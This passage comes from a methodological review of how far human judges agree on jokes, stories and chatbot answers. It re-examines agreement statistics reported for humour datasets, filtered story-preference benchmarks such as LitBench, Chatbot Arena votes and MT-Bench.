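In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small language model on jokes written in six comic styles, such as those of a cynic and an absurdist. To check the automatic judge they used to rank jokes, they had three people compare 60 pairs. For each pair, the evaluators saw a news headline and two jokes about it, without the names of the models that wrote them, and voted for the funnier joke. Ajayi and Mitra report 31.7% agreement among the three evaluators.

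The paper's appendix defines agreement as the share of pairs on which all three evaluators made the same choice, so 31.7% means they were unanimous on 19 pairs out of 60. Coin tosses would produce about 15 unanimous pairs, or 25%, compared with the 50% agreement expected between two people. With 19 unanimous pairs, any two evaluators agreed on an average of 54.4% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.09.

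With so few pairs, this result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance. Three people choosing by coin toss would be unanimous on at least 19 of 60 pairs about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for agreement between two evaluators runs from about 47% to 62%, which also includes the caption experts' level of agreement on their closer pairs.

The low figure is more surprising given how Ajayi and Mitra chose the evaluators. They selected three master's students in computer science or artificial intelligence from 12 candidates, partly because the three had agreed with one another on a trial set of jokes. This should have raised their agreement in the main study. Either the trial jokes were easier to tell apart, or the trial was too short to identify people with similar tastes.

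Some pairs were more closely matched than others. Ajayi and Mitra describe the comparison as "Good vs. Good", and many pairs did compare two versions of their own model. But five pairs compared their model with the untrained model they had built it from, which came near the bottom of their automatic rankings. Each match-up had only five pairs, too few to show whether the evaluators agreed more when one joke came from a much weaker model.

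### When the winner's name is the vote

*HumorGen* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412, which seems to indicate much better agreement. This figure includes the automatic judge's votes, but they don't explain the difference, because the judge matched individual human votes only 52.4% of the time. Agreement averaged about 53% over all the pairings among the three people and the judge, which would give an alpha of about 0.07 if the votes were coded as "left" and "right".

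The calculation probably used the name of the winning model as the vote. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) say they coded human votes this way in *HumorRank*, a companion paper about ranking joke-writing models. Suppose that nine models take part and two annotators compare a joke by GPT-5 with one by Kimi K2. The annotators can name only those two models, so they would match half the time even if they tossed coins. But alpha estimates chance agreement from the names of all the winners in the study, including the seven models that weren't in the pair. If all nine models win equally often, that estimate is only one in nine.

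With $m$ equally frequent winners, annotators who toss coins will therefore have an expected alpha of

$$\alpha_{\text{coin}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{m}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{m}} = \frac{m-2}{2(m-1)}$$

| Models in the study | Alpha from coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.46 |

A study can raise its alpha simply by including more models. Coding every vote as "left" or "right" avoids the problem.

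The same calculation accounts for the alpha in *HumorGen*, although its models did not appear equally often. The main version of the paper's own model was in 45 of the 60 pairs, two other versions were in 15 each, and nine more models were in five each. If annotators tossed coins, they would agree half the time, and two votes drawn at random from the whole study would name the same winner 18.75% of the time. Alpha would then be $(0.5 - 0.1875)/0.8125$, or about 0.38. With the actual agreement of about 53%, it would be about 0.43, close to the published 0.412. The paper doesn't state how the votes were coded, but no other explanation fits nearly as well. The alpha that Ajayi and Mitra call moderate is therefore only slightly above the 0.38 that coin tosses would produce.

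In *HumorRank*, three master's students compared 90 pairs of jokes about news headlines. Alpha was 0.416 for all three, and 0.334, 0.436 and 0.446 for the three pairings of students. If nine winners were equally frequent and there were no ties, choosing by coin toss would give an alpha of 0.44, and an alpha of 0.416 would mean that two students agreed on 48% of pairs.

But the students could also declare a tie, which lowers the alpha that random voting would produce. If each had called a tie at random on 10% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, alpha would be about 0.35. The published alpha of 0.416 would then mean they gave the same answer 47% of the time, compared with 41.5% by chance. An uneven distribution of winners would also lower the alpha expected from random voting. The three students may therefore have agreed somewhat more than chance, or not at all, and the published alphas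 aren't enough to tell which.

Ajayi and Mitra chose these pairs to be difficult, with two funny jokes in each, and they seem to have succeeded. Two language models acting as judges agreed on 82.9% of the full set of 25,200 comparisons. On the 90 pairs, their alpha was 0.505, which with nine equally frequent winners and no ties means they agreed only about 56% of the time. If the models disagreed more because the jokes were more evenly matched, people would probably have agreed more on pairs drawn at random from the tournament.

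The paper doesn't code votes the same way throughout. For the 25,200 comparisons, it reports an alpha of 0.658 between the two machine judges. This is exactly $2P - 1$ for 82.9% agreement, so those votes must have been coded by position. The machines' 0.658 is therefore on a different scale from the students' 0.416, and the two can't be compared directly. Coded by winner, the machines' alpha would have been about 0.80.

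The paper also reports that the students agreed with one of the automatic judges about as well as with each other, and presents this as support for the judge. If the students hardly agreed with each other, matching that level is a very low standard.

When a study compares only two kinds of text, coding by winner lowers kappa instead, as it did for the literary excerpts and for Motwani and colleagues' stories. *STORYTELLER* compared its system with six others but calculated a separate kappa for each opponent, so its high figures don't have the problem found in *HumorRank*. The caption experts' figures don't have it either, because the coding didn't depend on who wrote each caption.

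### Other audiences and other tasks

Agreement between separate groups of people can also depend on how far apart the jokes are in popularity. In *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game, players give funny replies to a set topic. One example topic is to tear up a coupon and say one line. A popular reply was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 topics from two websites where users vote on replies. For each topic, they chose the replies with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, plus a popular reply to an unrelated topic. Four native speakers then scored each reply from 0 to 4.

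The most popular replies averaged 2.56 for overall funniness, the middle ones 1.91, the least popular 1.23 and the unrelated ones 0.68. The published spreads appear to describe averages of four scores. If so, and if those averages roughly follow a bell curve, a panel of four would rate a random top reply above a random middle one about 76% of the time, above one of the least popular about 93% of the time, and above an unrelated one about 98% of the time.

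These percentages measure how often a small panel agrees with a website's voters, and two individuals would agree less often. Sakabe and colleagues had each person score only one kind of reply per topic. This kept the scores independent, but the data can't show which of two replies to a topic a person preferred.

Voters on Bokete, one of the two sites, may not have judged independently. Bokete shows how many votes each reply has received, so users may favour early replies or follow the majority, which can make them appear to agree more than they do. The other site, Oogiri-Chaya, hides the counts until voting has finished.

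Reddit votes raise a similar problem. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained programs to predict which of two jokes people would prefer, using three sources: votes on Reddit, the choices of hired assessors, and 2,543 comparisons by visitors to their own site, Humor Arena. Visitors could also call both jokes good or both bad, but the researchers dropped those answers before training. The program trained on Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on other Reddit jokes, but only 52% of the time on the assessors' choices and 51% on the visitors'.

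A difference in sense of humour between Reddit users and the assessors probably doesn't fully explain this. The program trained on the assessors' choices predicted Reddit votes correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for other choices by the assessors. If only taste differed, it should have done worse on Reddit. The Reddit pairs were probably easier because their jokes were further apart in popularity, and the program trained on Reddit votes may have learned to predict things other than funniness. Tikhonov and Ivanov note that a joke's votes also depend on when it appeared and how many people saw it.

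The highest agreement figure in research on humour, an average of 86.7%, comes from a different task. In *From Punchlines to Predictions* (Romanowski, Valois and Fukui, 2025), 11 people marked each sentence in transcripts of routines by six well-known stand-up comedians as funny or not. Agreement ranged from 83.7% for Ali Wong to 90.1% for Anthony Jeselnik. Most sentences in a routine set up the jokes, so people can agree on many of them without sharing a sense of humour. If each person had marked 10% of the sentences as funny, two people marking at random would agree 82% of the time, and 86.7% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.26. If they had marked 20%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.58. The paper doesn't report how many sentences people marked, so its percentage can't be compared with the caption experts' 60% to 70%.

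## Datasets that keep only the pairs people agree on

The caption experts agreed about 72% of the time on captions far apart in rank and about 60% of the time on closer ones, so a researcher can raise agreement just by choosing which pairs to keep. Most large collections of story comparisons involve such a choice. Researchers use them to train reward models or as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, and each test question needs a correct answer. A benchmark can therefore contain only pairs with a clear winner, even if readers disagree about most stories.

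### How much selection can do

Suppose two readers agree on 57% of pairs, and the share $p$ of the public preferring the first text varies across pairs with density $30p^2(1-p)^2$, which peaks at one half. If a researcher drops every pair on which the public divides more evenly than 75 to 25, about one pair in five remains. On those pairs, two readers agree 71% of the time and a single reader sides with the majority 82% of the time, even though readers' tastes have not changed.

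With small panels, selection can even produce agreement among people who choose at random. If seven people judge each pair by tossing a coin, at least six of them will make the same choice in 12.5% of pairs. A researcher who kept only those pairs would find raw agreement of 75% among the seven, but new readers tossing coins over the same pairs would agree half the time. To measure how far people agree, the researcher has to count the votes before the selection or ask new readers afterwards.

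### Upvotes as votes

The cheapest source of preferences is a website where readers already vote. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* calls these votes "found" judgments, as opposed to judgments that researchers elicit, and argues that people also learn a field's standards by watching what it rewards. But upvotes don't directly compare two stories, since a reader may upvote both stories in a pair or may never have seen one of them.

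*StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) used only extreme cases from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. It paired stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories on the same prompt that had zero or fewer, which gave 116,971 pairs. To check that upvotes reflect readers' opinions, the researchers had eight paid workers rate each of 400 stories, then kept the 200 on which the ratings varied least. Among those 200, the highly upvoted stories got higher ratings. This selection probably exaggerated the gap, though it would not create one by itself. Ratings near either end of a five-point scale can't vary much, so stories with very high or very low ratings were more likely to be kept.

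*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) filters pairs less strictly. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own upvotes. The winner also had to be the later of the two, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

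Under these rules, a story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10. If two equally popular stories received 24 independent upvotes between them, the chance of a gap of four or more would be 54%. Many losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, though the stories they lost to may have far more.

Fein and colleagues also built a training set using only the 10-upvote minimum and the required lead. It had 395,000 pairs, of which about 11% survived the remaining rules. Disagreement among readers can explain few of the removals. Balancing the lengths would keep about 70% of pairs, so roughly 63,000 reached that step. The timing rule, helped a little by limits on story length, must therefore have removed about five pairs in six. If posting order made no difference to votes, the timing rule would have removed about half.

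Posting early evidently helps a story a great deal on this forum, which is a good reason for the rule, because a later story that still wins has done so despite a disadvantage. However, the rule also discards pairs in which everyone would prefer the earlier story. We don't know what share of contested pairs the filters removed, because Fein and colleagues don't report how many pairs failed the 25% rule and no readers had compared the stories side by side.

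### What 78% accuracy means

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge of the *LitBench* test pairs, picked the story with more upvotes 73% of the time. The best reward models that Fein and colleagues trained did so 78% of the time. These figures, which they call agreement with human preferences, measure how often a model matches the reference label, not how often readers agree with each other. A model that always picked the majority's choice would score 100% even if readers split 55 to 45 on every pair.

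The 78% score does mean that the labels are not mostly noise. If a share $q$ of them were set by chance, no judge could expect to score above $1 - q/2$, so $q$ is at most 44%. The models saw only the texts, so whatever they learned to recognise must be in the texts.

The preferences in these pairs may largely reflect the taste of one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a joke. In one winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In three of the six prompts they tried, they asked off-the-shelf judges to predict Reddit upvotes rather than give an opinion on the writing. Their best reward model did poorly on five other writing tests, scoring between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. Those tests consist largely of edited or machine-written text, so the model may have struggled with unfamiliar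 material as well as different tastes.

Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model against human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Then 46 crowd-workers compared its highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked one, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The first version of the paper, released in July 2025, gave 57% against 41% and described the remainder as a "40% disagreement rate". This rate measures disagreement between readers and the model, and neither version reports how often the readers agreed with one another.

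A general leaning of 56.4% raises agreement between readers by only 0.8 of a percentage point. Readers may have agreed much more than that about particular pairs, sometimes against the model. If they did, the votes on each pair weren't independent, and the 56.4% is less certain than it looks. With around 460 votes and the level of agreement found for random extracts, its margin of error would be about seven points, so the range would include 50%.

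The fall from 78% to 56% has several possible causes. The reward model had not been trained on machine-written stories like the new ones. The choices also came from individuals, who don't always side with the majority.

### When two out of three always agree

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wanted a test of taste alone, without grammatical mistakes or factual errors to give the answer away. For their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, 20 language models each wrote five responses to every writing task. Automatic screening removed about 15% of responses for errors or for ignoring the task. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair of responses entered the dataset if it met three conditions:

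- At least two of three annotators favoured the same response.
- The scores differed by at least one point.
- The responses did not differ greatly in length or in other ways that could explain the preference.

This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The first condition would exclude nothing in a forced choice. When three people choose between two texts, at least two always agree, and any odd-sized panel will produce a majority. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, all 60 pairs had a winner, although the seven students hardly agreed more often than chance.

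Annotators can give tied scores, and a pair can fail the two-of-three rule only when they do. The table shows how the rule would sort pairs if annotators chose among the four scores at random, with each score equally likely.

| Three annotators' preferences | Two-of-three rule | Share of pairs under random scoring |
|---|---|---|
| All favour the same response | Kept | 10.5% |
| Two favour one response, the third favours the other | Kept | 31.6% |
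| Two favour one response, the third gives a tie | Kept | 21.1% |
| One favours each response, the third gives a tie | Dropped | 21.1% |
| One favours a response, two give ties | Dropped | 14.1% |
| All three give ties | Dropped | 1.6% |

If annotators scored at random, 63% of pairs would therefore pass the rule. Whether the required score gap excludes more pairs depends on how Ying and colleagues applied it, which they don't specify. If it applies to one annotator's scores, it excludes none, because anyone who favours a response on a whole-number scale has scored it at least a point higher. If it applies to the average of the three annotators' scores, 35% of randomly scored pairs would pass both tests.

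Even the stricter reading allows pairs that annotators disagree on. If three annotators score one response 3, 3 and 1 and the other 1, 1 and 2, the averages differ by exactly one point and the pair qualifies. But the third annotator disagrees with the first two about which response is better, so only one of the three pairings of annotators agrees. That is 33% agreement, below the 50% that coin tosses would produce on average.

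The annotators had eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples with agreed answers, so they were certainly not scoring at random. The researchers measured the annotators' agreement at the end of training, but the account of how the dataset was built includes neither that figure nor the share of pairs that passed the filters. That share could be very small. Each task had about 85 responses after screening, enough for 3,570 different pairs, so the researchers could have found 1,800 clear cases even if clear cases were rare.

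A reward model matched 81.8% of the English labels, which is the best evidence that they reflect more than chance. By the same reasoning as for *LitBench*, at most about 36% of those labels can be random. But the model may have picked up on differences in length as well as taste. The preferred English responses vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so some pairs must contain texts of quite different lengths.

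### When models vote first

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, used people mainly to check the verdicts of language models. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of four stories, one preferred and three rejected. In 624 sets, all four stories were by language models, and four other models ranked them. Xia and colleagues measured how well two rankings matched with Kendall's tau:

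$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{6}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of story pairs that two models put in the same order, $N_d$ the number they put in opposite orders, and 6 the number of pairs among four stories. An average of 0.6 means that two models order 80% of pairs the same way.

In 394 sets, the average was at least 0.6, and annotators saw the models' combined ranking and confirmed or corrected it. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. In the other 230 sets, people ranked the stories themselves, so disagreement among models did not remove a set from the benchmark.

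Another 600 sets each contained one human story from r/WritingPrompts and three written by models. Xia and colleagues assumed the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm this. They dropped the 91 sets marked "unsure" and kept 509, or 85%. They don't mention any set in which an annotator thought a machine's story was better. This is surprising, since general readers of literary excerpts chose the AI's text 57% of the time when judging quality. The annotators were students of English, whose tastes may be closer to those of the trained writers, but people also accept an answer more easily when they are asked to confirm it.

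People ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of StoryRMB, and Xia and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed. The results suggest that the models strongly influenced the labels. An automatic scoring method picked the preferred story in 94% of the sets written entirely by models, but in only 54% of those with a human story. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on StoryRMB, so accuracy on it can't be compared with *LitBench*'s 73%.

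Researchers can also use a model to choose which human judgments to keep. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters label more than 4,000 story pairs. For the first stage of training a reward model, they kept only the pairs on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriters twice, once with the stories in each order. About 1,400 pairs, or 35%, passed. Separate random guesses would have matched both times on 25% of pairs. Li and colleagues used the remaining pairs in a later stage. They also added pairs with no human label on which several models all agreed.

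### Is the filtering justified?

When the public is closely divided over a pair, the label often doesn't match what most people prefer. If the public splits 55 to 45, a panel of three will side with the minority 43% of the time, compared with 6% if the split is 85 to 15. A judge that always chose what most people prefer would therefore lose points on a test full of close pairs, so removing those pairs makes the scores easier to interpret.

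Fein and colleagues support their filters with an experiment. A small model trained on the 395,000 loosely filtered pairs reached 65% on the *LitBench* test. Another trained on 1.03 million pairs, with the timing rule but without the 10-upvote minimum or the balancing of lengths, reached 70%. Both did worse than a model trained on the much smaller final set. But the test pairs had gone through the same filters as that final set, which gave its model an advantage. For example, the model trained on 1.03 million pairs had learned to favor longer stories, which was bound to lower its score on a test where longer stories won only half the time.

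The main argument against filtering is that reward models also have to score contested pairs when they are used. A developer who uses one to choose between two drafts by the same chatbot will get a score for each, however evenly readers would divide. A high score on a filtered benchmark gives little assurance about choices that divide readers. The labels also treat the majority's preference as the only right answer, so when readers split 75 to 25, a quarter of them count as mistaken. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that *LitBench* reflects the consensus of these groups.

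Filtering is reasonable for testing whether a model can recognise strong shared preferences, but it makes these datasets poor evidence that such preferences are common. Researchers who collect individual votes could serve both purposes by publishing every vote, including those on discarded pairs. Fein and colleagues' study of new stories already has at least ten votes on every pair, enough to calculate how often one reader matches the majority of the others and compare that with the model's 56.4%.

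## Creative categories on chat-model comparison platforms

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects only one vote on each pair of texts, unlike Fein and colleagues' study of new stories. University researchers launched the free website in spring 2023, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of more than 3 million votes.

### One vote per comparison

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous language models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for one of the answers, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

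Each record holds the prompt, the two answers, the models' names and a single vote. The next visitor writes a new prompt and gets new answers, so nobody can calculate how often two voters would pick the same text, in creative writing or any other category. Some visitors judged the same two models more than once, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares their votes over time. But those visitors could write a different prompt each time, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a voter would repeat the same choice either.

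Even if Arena showed stored pairs to other visitors, they would lack some of what the first voter knew. For example, someone who asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement party knows whether that colleague enjoys being teased, but a second voter would have to guess.

The creative-writing ranking uses only the votes on prompts that a language model has labelled as creative writing. LMArena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* compares these labels with another language model's, which it treats as correct. The labeller found 96.6% of the creative-writing prompts, but only 66.7% of the prompts it put in the category belonged there. Together with its overall accuracy of 96.1%, these figures imply that it put about 11% of all prompts in the category. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 87.6% of the prompts a newer labeller put in the category belonged there. An older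 type of labeller scored 83.8% on the same test, so most of the apparent improvement from 66.7% may come from the change of test.

### How divided votes give a precise ranking

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a rating $R$ and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

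Suppose model A wins 55% of 10,000 votes against model B. Its lead is 35 rating points, with a 95% interval from 28 to 42, so A almost certainly ranks above B. With only 100 votes, the interval would run from −33 to 106, so the order would be uncertain.

Each of those 10,000 votes concerns a different pair of texts, so the same result could occur whether people hardly agree on anything or agree completely.

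| How the public would divide on each pair | A's share of the votes | Chance that two voters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 for A on every pair | 55% | 50.5% |
| 80 to 20 for A on half the pairs, 70 to 30 for B on the rest | 55% | 63% |
| Unanimous on every pair, for A on 55% of them | 55% | 100% |

These cases look identical in the data when each pair gets only one vote. In each case, a vote on a randomly chosen pair has a 55% chance of going to A, so the ranking and its margin of error are the same. A precise ranking therefore shows that the crowd has a reliable average preference, but two voters judging the same pair could still agree anywhere from 50.5% to 100% of the time.

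In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Arena's public log, which compared pairs of unchanging models rated at least 20 points apart, the stronger model won 66.7% of the 646,299 votes that picked a winner, with a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. That share implies that two voters who each picked a winner would agree at least 56% of the time, but it sets no useful upper limit on their agreement.

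The stronger model's share also showed no trend between January and August 2024. Over those months, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same two models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards rose while their relative preferences held steady. But those preferences are averages, which can hold steady however much individual voters disagree.

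In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), several crowd workers compared chatbots' replies to the same prompts. Their agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.1 and 0.5 across the experiments, but their votes produced statistically significant rankings of the chatbots.

Rankings are less reliable when there are few votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Two of the three models they tracked moved by five places. An average model appears only about 1,700 times in that dataset, so its win rate has a margin of error of more than two percentage points, and models with similar win rates can easily change places.

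### Asking experts to vote again

Chiang and colleagues came closest to collecting second votes by having graduate students at Berkeley relabel a sample of 160 Arena comparisons. Each comparison paired GPT-4-Turbo with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts online.

Agreement between the original voters and the experts ranged from 72.8% to 83.1%. Chiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. However, GPT-4-Turbo won between 76% and 89% of the comparisons, depending on who judged them. The last column below shows how often two people would have agreed if each had favoured GPT-4-Turbo at their actual rate but otherwise voted at random, assuming they always picked a winner.

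| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement found | Expected from the shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Experts 1 and 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Experts 1 and 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

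Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the models. Voters and experts agreed only about five percentage points more often than their general preference for GPT-4-Turbo alone would produce, and in one case slightly less often. At this sample size, each figure has a margin of error of five to seven points. Arena's leading models today are much closer to one another than GPT-4-Turbo was to Llama-2-13B, so a second voter would probably agree with the first less often now.

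The sample also covered every topic. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors, but checking facts would do little to settle which of two poems is better. The researchers attribute the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to prompts without a correct answer, and nearly all creative writing prompts are of this kind.

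Zhao and colleagues tested such open-ended questions directly, though with essays on social questions, not fiction. Four computer science undergraduates judged answers to prompts like "How can the education system be improved?" They had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. Their Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five qualities, and averaged about 0.06. For writing style alone, it averaged 0.08, which would mean 54% agreement in a balanced forced choice.

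The result also makes careless voting hard to detect. A visitor who clicks at random will often disagree with others, but so will an attentive visitor judging an open-ended answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing visitors' rankings of models instead, because people tend to agree more about models than about single answers.

### Ties and predictable votes

Arena's log records how often voters did not pick a winner. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The log also marks prompts that call for creativity, so anyone could calculate the tie rate for those prompts. However, the mark covers more than the creative-writing category. A fair comparison with coding would also need votes from the same months, because "both are bad" votes became more common over time.

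A high tie rate would suggest that the two answers were often close in quality. It would not show that voters disagree, since two voters can agree that a pair is tied.

Predictions are more useful. If a program can predict a stranger's vote from the texts alone, then voters must have something in common. This gives a lower limit on agreement even when each pair has only one vote. On a pair that the public splits $m$ to $1-m$, with $m$ the larger share, no program can be right more than a fraction $m$ of the time on average. By the formula used for the *New York Times* quiz, a program with accuracy $a$ over many pairs therefore guarantees that

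$$P \geq \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge about 3,000 Arena comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 64% of the time with ties included, and 87% of the time in the 1,944 cases where both picked a winner. By the formula, two voters would agree on at least 77% of pairs like those 1,944. These were the easier pairs, however, because GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie, and so left it out, if the verdict changed.

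The same calculation for creative writing would need only the program's accuracy at predicting votes on those prompts, and the 55,000 votes that Zhao and colleagues used come with the texts. But low accuracy gives only a weak lower limit on agreement. If a program predicted 65% of creative-writing votes correctly, agreement would have to be at least 54.5%, but it could be much higher if the program had missed something that readers share.

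### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues also built MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions on which different people judged the same pairs of answers. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One writing task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

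Six models answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. On the first answers, two people agreed 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% of the time when both picked a winner. The figures for the follow-ups were 67% and 82%. Dropping ties removed a third of the cases.

Two features of the study probably raised agreement. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant, so many pairs had an obvious loser. And when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether they wanted to change their vote. They were willing to in 34% of these cases. If the final votes included those changes, people agreed more with one another because they had moved toward GPT-4's choices.

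Zheng and colleagues report agreement between people only for the whole set, but they report GPT-4's consistency by category. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs, 68% of roleplay pairs, 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. Low consistency therefore isn't specific to creative writing, and a model's sensitivity to order is poor evidence of whether people agree.

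The public votes would allow agreement to be measured by category. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 761 comparisons with at least two human judgments, 599 of them with exactly two. If the 761 are evenly spread, each category has about 95, enough to measure agreement to within about ten percentage points.

*STABLEVAL* (2026) reports a much lower figure for the same dataset, 53.0% agreement between pairs of annotators. But it seems to count votes on each response, not on each pair of responses. Its total of 960 responses matches what six models would produce by answering 80 questions and a follow-up to each. Under that method, if one voter preferred a response to LLaMA-13B's and another preferred GPT-4's to that same response, they would count as disagreeing even though they had judged different pairs.

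### Agreement by category in German

The best available breakdown comes from *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (Weber, Thellmann and colleagues, 2024), which used a German translation of the questions. People compared answers from two versions of a small language model and could choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as unhelpful.

| Category | First answers | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
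| Mathematics | 85% | 77% |
| Humanities | 77% | 66% |
| Reasoning | 60% | 66% |
| Extracting information | 48% | 62% |
| Coding | 61% | 33% |
| Science and technology | 54% | 26% |
| Writing | 46% | 29% |
| Roleplay | 33% | 41% |
| All questions | 56% | 52% |

Annotators agreed least on writing and roleplay questions, at about 37% each on average. That is only slightly above the 25% to 30% expected by chance, as implied by the overall kappas of 0.37 and 0.36.

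However, the percentages are based on only 66 first answers and 62 follow-ups across all eight categories, or about eight per category in each set. The ten-point gap between coding and the creative categories could easily be due to chance, but the gap of more than 40 points between mathematics and the creative categories probably isn't.

The mathematics figure may also have little to do with choosing the better answer. Weber and colleagues found the model too weak at mathematics, reasoning and coding for a meaningful comparison, and people can easily agree that two wrong sums are both unhelpful. Stories are seldom wrong in that way, so annotators have to decide which they prefer. The high agreement on humanities questions is more informative because it shows, at least in a small sample, that people can agree about long, open-ended answers.

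### Repeated votes on visual work

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) collected the repeated votes that Arena lacks, but not on writing. Creative professionals judged landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Five evaluators in each field compared and rated outputs from four models at three stages of work, from first ideas to final corrections.

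Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all evaluators rank the outputs identically. Random rankings by five people would average 0.2, not 0. If each published figure compares the rankings of $m = 5$ people, the average correlation between two of them is

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

For advertising images, $W$ rose from 0.345 at the first stage to 0.549 at the last, and the correlation rose from about 0.18 to 0.44. For landing pages, $W$ fell from 0.484 to 0.333, and the correlation fell from about 0.36 to 0.17. Hopkins and colleagues explain that late advertising images still had checkable faults, such as unreadable text, while all four models' final landing pages worked, so evaluators judged the pages by personal preference. Evaluators also agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how appealing it looked.

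## Comparison with factual, coding and safety judgments

Many answers about facts, code and safety have faults that people can check, as the late-stage advertising images did, so one might expect more agreement about them than about stories or jokes. Published figures seem to support this, although they differ in much more than subject. Two annotators commonly give the same safety label to more than 80% of texts, while two general readers prefer the same literary excerpt about 55% of the time.

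### What makes two figures comparable

A direct comparison needs the same statistic, the same treatment of ties and similar annotators, because expertise can raise or lower agreement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects published agreement figures for hundreds of criteria used to judge writing. On the credibility of news articles, experts reached an alpha of 0.75 to 0.83 and crowd workers 0.44 to 0.48. On the quality of summaries, experts reached 0.41 and crowd workers 0.49.

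The gap in quality between the two texts is harder to match across subjects. One of two answers to a sum may be wrong, which makes the choice easy, but two competent poems rarely differ in that way. Agreement also depends on the task, and many safety and factual figures come from people who labelled one text at a time, whereas most figures for stories and jokes come from people who chose between two.

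Studies in which one group of people judged several kinds of material come closest to meeting these conditions, so they deserve the most weight.

### One group of annotators, eleven kinds of task

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired 16 annotators to compare chatbot answers to 438 instructions. For each instruction, they compared answers by four models with an answer by Llama-3.1-405B, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair. They could call a tie but did so only 4.9% of the time.

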